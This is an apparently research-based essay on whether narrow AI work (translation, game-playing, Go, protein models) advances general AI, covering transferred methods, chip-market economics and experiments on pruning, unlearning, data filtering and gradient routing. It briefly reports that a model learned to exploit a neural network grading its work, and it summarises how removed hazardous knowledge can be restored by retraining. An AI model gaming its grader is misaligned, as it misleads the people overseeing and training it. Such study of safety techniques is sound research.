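That program still read its input one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this step and relied on attention to connect the words. In the resulting design, the transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with every word's key, and the matches set the weights:

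output for word i = sum over words j of (weight of j for i) × (value of j)

weight of j for i ∝ exp(query of i · key of j ÷ √d)

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and d is the length of a query. During training, a computer can do this calculation for all the words at once, which suits chips built for parallel work. The largest version trained for 3.5 days on eight chips and beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation by more than 2 BLEU points. It also did well at identifying the grammatical structure of English sentences, an early sign that it was useful for more than translation.

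The path into general-purpose models is short. In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict ordinary text, which needs no translated sentence pairs, and called it GPT, for "generative pre-trained transformer". Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, counts attention, the transformer and generative pre-training among the field's core ideas. Translation researchers also adapted byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces, and developers of general models still use it. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found both the transformer and byte-pair encoding in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two general-purpose models with published designs. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.)

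### Video games and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In the mid-2010s, DeepMind used this method to train deep networks to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game's score as the reward.

Many useful tasks have no score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip, although most people recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers by giving each clip a total reward, R:

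probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A's total is 2 higher than B's, for example, the predicted probability is about 88%. The simulated robot then practised using the predicted reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. It learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

This method became reinforcement learning from human feedback when two chatbot answers replaced the two clips. Lecture slides from City University of Hong Kong (2026) list ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as models that developers aligned with it. The training algorithms also carried over to chatbots. Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated robots with an algorithm called TRPO. OpenAI tested its successor, PPO, on simulated robots and Atari games, and also used it to train the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

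This case should worry a funder more than the others, because Christiano and colleagues were partly motivated by safety. They wanted to give AI systems goals closer to what people intend. Their method worked well enough to help turn language models into popular products, which brought in money for more capable models.

### Go

A Go board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate who was winning. A tree search then looked ahead along the most promising lines. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, without using human games.

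It is harder to establish the link from AlphaGo to today's reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero", without naming them. He was more specific about AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements. He also credited an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" for Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis knows how Gemini works, but he was writing for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, and "inspired by" could mean that the systems share an algorithm or only a goal.

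The best-documented case outside Google gives less support to the link between narrow problems and general methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a Chinese reasoning model, lists a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's among its unsuccessful attempts. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, whereas a language model chooses each piece of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the search grows much faster. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to evaluate half-finished reasoning as AlphaGo evaluated half-finished games.

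DeepSeek had more success with plain reinforcement learning. It used simple rules to check whether an answer was right or a program ran, and added rewards based on human preferences only at the last stage (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, DeepSeek used rules because it had found that a model could learn to exploit a neural network that graded its work.

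AlphaGo had shown that a program rewarded only for winning could surpass the human players it learned from, and this may have encouraged people to try the same with reasoning. But reinforcement learning is much older than AlphaGo. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet suggested that OpenAI's o3 might search through lines of reasoning much as AlphaZero searched through moves, but he called this speculation. The evidence therefore supports the claims that AlphaGo influenced Gemini, though the size of that influence is unknown, and that DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's approach without success.

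### Chollet's objection

In 2019, after researchers had published most of these methods, Chollet argued that mastering a known task "does not teach us anything about achieving flexibility and generality". His most extreme example was a lookup table that stores a good move for an enormous number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but its builders would learn nothing about intelligence.

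Chollet also gave real examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but what its makers learned from building it helped only with chess and similar board games. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play, but weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. As far as Chollet knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used for anything outside board games.

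Chollet was right about the trained systems. AlexNet cannot translate a sentence, and AlphaGo cannot play Atari. But his claim about what researchers learn was too strong, and the transformer was already evidence against it. He could reply that language models of that period were not flexible either, since GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 on ARC-AGI, his test of adapting to unfamiliar puzzles, and even GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, however, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. Although OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, Chollet wrote for ARC Prize that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. OpenAI built o3 from a language model and reinforcement learning, so methods that began in translation and games had contributed to a system that was flexible by Chollet's standard.

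A weaker version of his argument still holds. Developers who improve a system by adding data about one task or coding in expert knowledge learn little that is useful elsewhere, but those who improve how a network learns may learn a lot, even if they test the network only on photographs.

### Which methods spread

Convolution and residual connections both helped win the same image-recognition contest, with the same kind of data, but the transformer uses only residual connections. The assumptions behind the two methods can explain this difference, but the data and the number of competitors cannot.

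| Method | First success | What it assumes | Use in general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Photographs | Nearby points belong together | Not in the original transformer |
| Residual connections | Photographs | Almost nothing | In every standard transformer |
| Attention | Translation | The input divides into pieces | Central |
| Learning from preferences | Games and simulated robots | People can compare two results | Standard in training chatbots |
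| Tree search with learned judgement | Go | Limited moves and a clear winner | Uncertain; DeepSeek abandoned it |
| Triangle updates | Proteins | The input has a shape in space | No known use |
| Deep Blue's chess knowledge | Chess | The rules and strategy of chess | None |

Some methods were easier to transfer because the old and new tasks used similar data. The transformer could already process sentences, so OpenAI hardly had to change it to predict text. But preference learning spread from simulated robots to language models even though joint movements are nothing like language, because people can compare two outputs of almost any kind.

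Competition alone is a poor guide to whether a narrow problem will produce general methods. Photograph sorting and translation both had many rival teams and a shared score, which helped good ideas get noticed quickly. Computer chess and protein folding also had rivals and scores, but produced much less that other fields could use. Competition probably speeds up a field's work whether or not the results are useful elsewhere.

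The researchers' aims may matter more. DeepMind and OpenAI used games because they were convenient tests of general learning methods, not because anyone needed a better Atari player, so it is hardly surprising that the research produced general methods. A charity that pays for a malaria drug predictor is funding a different kind of project, provided that its researchers judge their success by the drugs.

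These cases are also a biased sample, since they are famous because their methods spread. A fair test would take all the narrow projects of a given year and count how many contributed to general AI. Barnett instead started from two general models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 methods used in their pre-training. Of these, 26 date from 2020 or later, and judging by their titles, most of those came from work on language models or on training very large networks. General AI now seems to produce most of its own methods. But the list leaves out post-training and anything that companies keep secret, and it gives the transformer the same weight as a minor saving of memory. One method as important as the transformer could outweigh dozens of narrow projects that contributed nothing.

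### Whether somebody else would have found them

Most of these methods closely resembled other work. Kaiming He and colleagues described "highway networks", a design with similar shortcuts, as concurrent work. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and mainly scaled it up. Before the transformer, other teams had used attention within a single text, and some had already replaced word-by-word reading with convolution to save time. If any one of these projects had not existed, general AI would probably have arrived only slightly later.

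The same evidence is less reassuring about narrow research as a whole. According to Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Jürgen Schmidhuber claims to have introduced a form of attention in 1992. If so, the idea had little effect for more than twenty years, until translation researchers had the data and chips to make it work and a score that showed it worked. Bahdanau, one of those researchers, has said that he lacked the foresight to imagine attention as a network's core operation. Funders therefore can't rely much on researchers' predictions about whether their methods will spread to general AI.

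Stopping large general models would not have prevented most of this work either, because it needed little computing power. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of his 36 methods, including the transformer, with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. If a government halted large training runs but left narrow research alone, researchers would therefore still develop some new general methods, and anyone who later broke or outlasted the halt could use them.

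## Shared chips, money and demand

Even a narrow project that produces no new methods can help general AI, because its chip orders help pay for the development of better chips, which chatbot developers can also buy. Economists have studied this effect in older technologies, such as the electric motor, and their theory suggests it can be powerful. How much it matters in AI depends mainly on what share of the chips narrow projects buy.

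### How one user's demand helps another

In the standard theory, set out in *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a general-purpose technology has uses in many sectors, keeps improving, and makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Electric motors are one example. They supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Steam engines drove machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to the engine. Small electric motors made power cheaper and also let factory owners put each machine wherever it suited the work.

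AI could be a general-purpose technology without any general-purpose models, even if every AI system were as narrow as AlphaFold. The motor in a washing machine only washes clothes, but electric motors as a whole changed most industries.

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one supplier sells to many sectors. The supplier, for example a chip company, chooses the quality of its product, z. Each sector a chooses how far to develop its own technology, T_a, to make the following as large as possible:

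sector's net gain = π_a(w, z, T_a) − C_a(T_a)

Here π_a is what the sector earns, w is the price of a chip and C_a is the cost of the sector's research. The crucial assumption is that better chips raise the return on a sector's own research. A cleverer protein model, for instance, is worth more if chips are fast enough to run it. Each sector therefore does more research when chips improve, and the supplier makes better chips when its customers do more research, because they then buy more. Economists write these responses as reaction functions, where c is the cost of making one more chip:

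T_a = R_a(z, w)

z = R_s(all the T_a, c)

The market settles at values that satisfy all of these equations at once. Suppose there are only two sectors, the price stays fixed, and the functions are simple (the numbers are invented):

T_protein = 1 + ½z

T_chatbot = 9 + ½z

z = ½(T_protein + T_chatbot)

The solution is z = 10, with protein research at 6 and chatbots at 14. If a charity pays for one more unit of protein research, the 1 in the first equation becomes a 2 and chip quality rises by ½. Better chips lead each sector to do ¼ more, which raises chip quality by another ¼, and so on. These increases in chip quality add up to 1, twice the initial rise. Chip quality ends at 11 and chatbots at 14.5, even though the charity funded only protein research.

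Bresnahan and Trajtenberg considered such gains good and argued that markets produce too few of them, because buyers in each sector don't take account of how their purchases help other sectors. These gains are the problem for someone who wants to slow general AI.

They also noticed that some buyers matter far more than others. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted electronic components well beyond what suppliers could make, was willing to pay a lot for them, and took on some of the suppliers' risk by promising to buy. The Bell telephone system and IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances. A university that rents ordinary chips for a few weeks doesn't ask suppliers for better technology or take on their risk.

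The model assumes that the supplier can make any number of chips at the same cost each, so it leaves out shortages. When factories are already full, each chip that goes to a protein laboratory is one fewer for chatbot companies, so demand for narrow AI may slow general AI for a while before that demand pays for new factories. Any number of people can use the same software, so if weather forecasters improve a free programming tool for training networks, chatbot developers can use the new version the same day.

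### What economists have measured

Several studies have tested whether AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, compared 21 new technologies using about 202 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. For each technology they counted the research jobs, calculated the share of its jobs that were in research, and measured how evenly both kinds of job were spread across industries. By 2019 machine learning had more research jobs than any other technology in the study, spread across more of the economy. It would not have stood out in 2010, when few industries used it.

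Patents show a similar pattern. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) used four methods to identify AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. All four agreed on only 1.36% of the patents that any of them counted as AI, but each method's set of patents showed growth, a wide range of uses and links to many other technologies. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) examined about 134,000 computing papers and found that deep learning had spread quickly into new fields and had an impact there.

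These studies are good evidence that AI spreads to its users. But a funder who worries about general AI needs to know how much users' demand improves AI in return, and they offer little evidence on that. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that many researchers use microscopes without ever improving one. Any improvement from demand may also be slow. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb stress that users have to reorganise their work before a new technology benefits them. They cite American hospitals that adopted electronic records in places with few specialist computer staff, and that still had much higher costs and little benefit six years later.

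Spillovers between firms are easier to measure. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects that usually occur together. One firm's research can help another that uses similar technology, but it can also take away the other's customers. To tell these apart, they measured how close firms were in technology, using their patents, and how close they were in the market, using their sales. The technological measure is

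closeness of firms i and j = sum over fields of (i's share × j's share) ÷ √(sum of i's shares² × sum of j's shares²)

where a share is the fraction of a firm's patents in a given field. If one firm has all its patents in neural networks and another has half there and half in chemistry, their closeness is 0.71. With no fields in common it is 0.

Firms with good prospects may do more research anyway, which could look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal tax breaks, which altered the cost of research. They found that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms, and estimated society's return at 58% and the firm's at 14%.

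These effects are large, but nobody can convert them into months of progress in general AI, because they measure economic gains across all kinds of research. According to Bloom and colleagues, smaller firms produce smaller benefits for society because they work more in technological niches. This is useful to funders because a project on the geometry of protein chains is in such a niche, while a project on training neural networks more cheaply is not, whatever its data are about.

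Spillovers also matter only if someone is able to use them. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020 and found that writing AI papers with researchers in other regions led to more AI patents. Almost all of the gain went to regions where private companies did most of the research. This is little reassurance about general AI, because its leading developers are private companies with large research staffs.

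### Chips made for video games

Sales of harmless products have funded better electronics from the start. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into radios and televisions. For AI, the clearest example is video games. Drawing a moving scene means calculating the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Most of this work is multiplication and addition, and many pixels can be calculated at once because they don't depend on one another. Graphics chips therefore do thousands of simple calculations in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic.

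Video game players wanted more realistic games and kept buying faster graphics chips. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use these chips for other calculations. Five years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. They expected that faster graphics chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Klinger and colleagues say that graphics chips and large collections of labelled data from the web helped make deep learning practical.

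The early designers of graphics chips didn't need to foresee any of this. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, wrote an inventor's expected gain as

V(A) − r + k × (inventor's share of V(A, B))

V(A) is what the invention earns in its first market, and r is what it costs to develop. V(A, B) is the extra value from combining it with another invention, B, and k is the inventor's estimate of the chance that this will happen. For graphics chips and neural networks in the 1990s, k must have been close to zero. Companies developed the chips anyway because games alone made V(A) larger than r. The makers of a harmless product may therefore not know whether it will help general AI, so asking them is of limited use.

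But games had this effect under unusual conditions. They created a mass market for chips with almost exactly the kind of speed that neural networks needed, at a time when hardly anyone bought chips for AI. Scientists who ran simulations also wanted parallel chips, so something similar might have arrived later without games. Today AI developers are huge customers themselves, and chip companies design products specially for them, so a new harmless market would have to be enormous to make a comparable difference.

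Some harmless markets also fund general AI directly. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, which narrow systems help to target, and both spend some of that revenue on general models. A charity's protein project makes no such profits that could fund general models.

### How much computing scientific models need

Scientific models need very little computing power compared with general AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models, most of them specialised. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP among the models for which it could be estimated from the developers' papers.

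For models that process sequences, training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of items in the training data. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, or around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP assuming realistic efficiency. The developer of ESM3, a protein model, reported about 10²⁴ FLOP for its largest version.

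By comparison, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply notes that the largest may have used more.

| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
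| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | 3 × 10²¹ | About 170,000 times as much |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1 × 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2 × 10²⁴ | 250 times as much |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | General | At most 10²⁶ | At least 5 times as much |
| Grok 4 | General | 5 × 10²⁶ | — |

A limit on training compute, like those some laws already use, could therefore restrict the largest general models while leaving nearly all scientific models unaffected.

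The gap in training compute between biology models and leading general language models is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for leading protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialised models such as AlphaFold, compared with about fivefold a year for leading general language models. But the biology estimates are very uncertain, and compute for protein language models may be growing as fast as compute for general ones. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, had already described a marked slowdown in biology models after rapid growth from 2017 to 2021.

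Epoch AI suspects that the slower growth is partly due to biologists lacking good data more than chips. If so, a charity can help by paying for laboratory measurements, which use hardly any AI chips.

### Narrow science's share of the chips

There is no good direct measurement of how many AI chips narrow science uses, but a rough estimate is possible. The largest data centre of December 2025 could train more than 20 GPT-4-scale models each month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Each model takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, enough to repeat AlphaFold 2's training every 20 seconds or Evo 2's every four hours.

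Suppose that 20 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's biology database each used as much compute as Evo 2, and that the rest each used a thousandth as much. The data centre could have trained all of them in about three days. Even if all 1,196 had used as much compute as Evo 2, it would have needed six months.

Training runs account for only part of the demand for chips. Researchers also run experiments that fail, drug companies keep some models secret, and finished models need chips to run. Biohub's *AI models* describes an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins. If a chip needed ten seconds for each protein, about 2,200 chips would take a year to process them all. That is a lot for biology, but pre-training a leading general model can use a hundred thousand chips for months.

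Multiplying the three days by 50 to allow for all this gives about five months of work at one data centre, spread over roughly a year and a half of model releases. If that data centre had a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, biology's share would be between 1% and 2%. Both the 50 and the twentieth are guesses, so the true share could easily be several times smaller or larger. Weather, materials and other sciences would add something, but narrow science as a whole probably uses no more than a few per cent.

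Spending supports the same conclusion. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs millions of dollars, and at most close to $10 million according to Epoch AI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about a thousand such runs.

Commercial narrow AI must use far more computing power than narrow AI for science. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the five best-resourced developers of general AI together probably used less than half. Some of the rest went to other companies' general models, but some probably went to narrow systems that rank adverts and choose videos for billions of people.

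A market share can be turned into a rough delay. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If narrow AI makes the market larger by a fraction s, then the time the market would otherwise take to grow by that much is

years gained = ln(1 + s) ÷ ln(2.5)

For s = 1%, this is about four days. If all narrow AI, including advertising, bought a fifth of the chips, it would be about three months. The calculation assumes that chips improve in step with sales, but new designs and factories take years, and at present extra orders may leave fewer chips for chatbots. For narrow science, though, the figure is so small that even a large error would hardly matter. A charity that funds a protein model has much more reason to worry about the methods it publishes than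 about the chips it rents.

Scientists also pay the developers of general AI directly, through subscriptions to language models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models in their work almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. A narrow tool that replaced some of that use could slightly reduce the money available for general AI.

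### If governments restricted general AI

Narrow AI's share of chips is small partly because general AI buys so many. If general AI used 80 of every 100 chips, commercial narrow AI 19 and narrow science 1, a halt to general AI would immediately raise science's share to 5%. Chips would also become cheap. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. Companies with idle new chips would look for other customers, and in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model a lower price brings in sectors that could not afford the technology before. If science then used ten times as many chips, it would account for about a third of the smaller market.

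Chips would still improve more slowly than they do now, because total demand would have fallen from 100 to 29. This would also hurt narrow AI, because chatbot companies now pay for most of the progress in chips and protein researchers benefit almost for free. In the earlier numerical example, removing the chatbot sector makes chip quality settle at 0.67 instead of 10, and protein research falls from 6 to 1.3. The drop represents progress that would never happen, since real chips would not get worse. Biologists might lose less than the example suggests, because data limit them more than computing power does, but fields that rely on very large simulations could lose a lot.

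A short halt would leave little time for narrow AI to affect chip design. Over a decade or more, drug design, driverless cars and advertising could pay for several new generations of chips, and anyone who broke the halt or waited for it to end could use those chips to train a general model. Sales to gamers were enough to pay for the development of the chips that trained AlexNet, and narrow AI could become a larger market than games were then.

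## Experiments on making a strong model that is narrow

If governments halted general AI development, developers would have to train strong narrow models from scratch or extract them from existing general models. Michaud and colleagues tried both, using an artificial puzzle, handwritten digits and computer code.

### Learning a hard skill on its own

The puzzle is about parity, which means whether a set of digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few digits are switches, and each switch stands for a simple task, which is to give the parity of certain fixed positions in the rest of the string (1 for odd, 0 for even). When several switches are on, the network has to give the parity of all their positions together. It has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

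Suppose switch A picks out positions 1, 4 and 6, switch B picks out positions 2, 3 and 5, and the string after the switches is 101100.

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

A network that can already do A and B can work out the combined answer from those two answers, because the combined answer is 1 exactly when they differ. A network that can't do A and B has to find all six positions at once. If it leaves out even one, it is right only half the time, so partial progress gives training almost no signal.

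The main experiment had four switches with four positions each, scattered over 64 digits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. Another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

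Networks with two hidden layers learned the mixture much faster than networks with one. This fits the idea that one layer computes the simple parities and the next combines them. But the mixture also helped networks with a single hidden layer, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require somewhat broader training. The only extra tasks were the four components of the hard one, and none was as unrelated to it as Roman history is to chemistry. A developer who knew the components of a skill could teach those and leave out everything else. But nobody has a list of the components of drug design or programming, and training on everything is an inefficient way to include the right ones without knowing what they are. It is also unclear whether the effect is as strong in real tasks as in this contrived puzzle.

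### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer who already has a general model can try to remove the parts that a narrow task doesn't need. In pruning, the developer deletes neurons and then retrains what is left. To decide which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each one a score:

score = size of the change in the average loss on the chosen task when the neuron is missing

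They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. In language models, testing every neuron would take too long, so they estimated the scores from the gradients that training already computes.

On the parity puzzle, they trained networks on two unrelated groups of tasks and pruned them to keep only one. This worked for some networks, but in others the unwanted skill partly returned after a little retraining. The outcome depended heavily on the random weights a network had started with. They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty added to the loss:

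total = loss + λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, applies to every neuron in use, so neurons that serve only the unwanted skill shrink towards zero. After applying the penalty and pruning, Michaud and colleagues could not recover that skill.

For handwritten digits, they began with a network that recognised all ten with 98.7% accuracy and tried to make a smaller one for even digits only. Pruning reached 97% accuracy with less data than distillation or training from scratch. It also produced smaller networks, as the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

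The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion weights. Michaud and colleagues pruned it and retrained it on Python code. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to predict Python well than models trained from scratch, whether or not the latter had a larger Llama model as a teacher. This is unsurprising, since the pruned models kept some of what Llama had learned in its original training. Pruning is therefore useful to someone who already has a general model, but this result does not suggest that anyone could build such a narrow model without starting from a general one.

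Deleting parts of Llama at random worked nearly as well as targeted deletion. Random deletion did more damage at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, the targeted and random versions each lost half of their neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After retraining, both had a loss of about 1.3, the same as the original model. If Llama's knowledge of Python were stored in a few neurons, random deletion should have done lasting harm. The knowledge may instead be spread over much of the network and mixed with everything else. Another possibility is that the scores used to choose what to delete were a poor measure of what mattered. They correlated well with the true effect of a deletion for neurons (0.80), but hardly at all for channels (0.05).

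Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. Although these models are small, they may not be narrow, because some of Llama's other abilities may have survived in the remaining neurons. The researchers also note that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

An advantage of distillation is that the student starts with random weights and can learn only from the teacher's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers suppressed a skill in a teacher and then trained a new student on its outputs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. The need for a teacher also limits the risk of advancing general capabilities. The *International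 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly improve the best models, though it can spread their abilities to developers with less money.

### Leaving one subject out

Other researchers want a general model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject. A developer of narrow AI would instead remove all but a small part of the model's knowledge. These experiments are still useful because they show how much one ability declines when another is missing.

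Unlearning changes a trained model so that it does badly on a chosen subject. RMU, a widely used method, trains the model further to scramble its internal signals for text on that subject and preserve them for other text. The result is fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining one such model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of what it had apparently lost. It also cites a finding that current methods mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

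Filtering removes a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Software searched each document for listed terms, and in one version a small neural network then checked the documents that contained them. The stricter version, without this second check, removed about 8% of documents. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did much worse than an unfiltered model on tests of this biology but about as well on unrelated tests. However, they answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

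Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and they filtered individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after one seven-thousandth of the training compute. It did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It also became slightly worse at biology, but its scores in other sciences did not noticeably fall. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models in medicine grew with model size, so general ability did not make up for the missing subject, at least at these sizes.

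A filter will always miss some of the text it should remove. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), deals with this by controlling where in the network the learning happens. It adds a mask to the usual training step:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

When the text is about the restricted subject, the mask is 1 for a reserved group of weights and 0 for the rest, so only the reserved weights change. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

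*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) improved the method and applied it to biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia, using about 5% more computing power. The paper also tested how well the method works when labels are missing, using children's stories in English and Spanish. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but deleting the reserved weights left it with only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million tokens. The reserved weights had already begun to specialise in Spanish, so they absorbed most of the unlabelled text too.

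The same idea can produce several versions of a model from one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data.

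Filtering and gradient routing both require training a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, found a way to separate a subject within an existing model. Their method works on models made of many "experts", small sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens. They added new experts, trained them on the restricted subject and the original experts on everything else, and then deleted the new experts. A final round of light unlearning targeted the knowledge that remained. One model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 83% to 32%, where guessing would give 25%.

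These methods differ most in what happens when somebody trains the model further.

| Method | Subject removed | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | Knowledge fully restored after 50 steps |
| Strict filtering (the same experiment) | Biology | Fully restored after 350 steps |
| Gradient routing (the same experiment) | Biology | Fully restored after 350 steps |
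| Filtering of tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | Restored with 13 times as much text as after RMU |
| Filtering of documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | Hazardous biology | Substantial resistance to 10,000 steps on relevant text |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | Hazardous biology | Test accuracy rose from 32% to 43%, compared with 44% to 78% after RMU |

For the last result, Jin and colleagues used ordinary training data, put the new experts back before the training, and deleted them again at the end. This shows that a careful developer can keep improving a model without bringing the subject back. It is weaker evidence about whether someone who has only the public version could restore the subject. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that even after filtering, a person with enough data can teach the model the subject again.

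Encouragingly for narrow AI, removing one factual subject only slightly worsens a model's performance on related subjects and barely affects distant ones. A chemistry model might therefore need some physics and biology but no Roman history. None of these experiments tested that directly by removing most subjects and checking whether performance on the remaining one fell. They also provide little evidence about the abilities that make loss of control possible, such as planning. Planning is harder to filter out than a subject like virology because people make plans in text about almost everything, and a filter that removed all of it would leave very little to train on.

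### Scores that rise together

General-purpose models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, which seems at first to be evidence against strong narrow models. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

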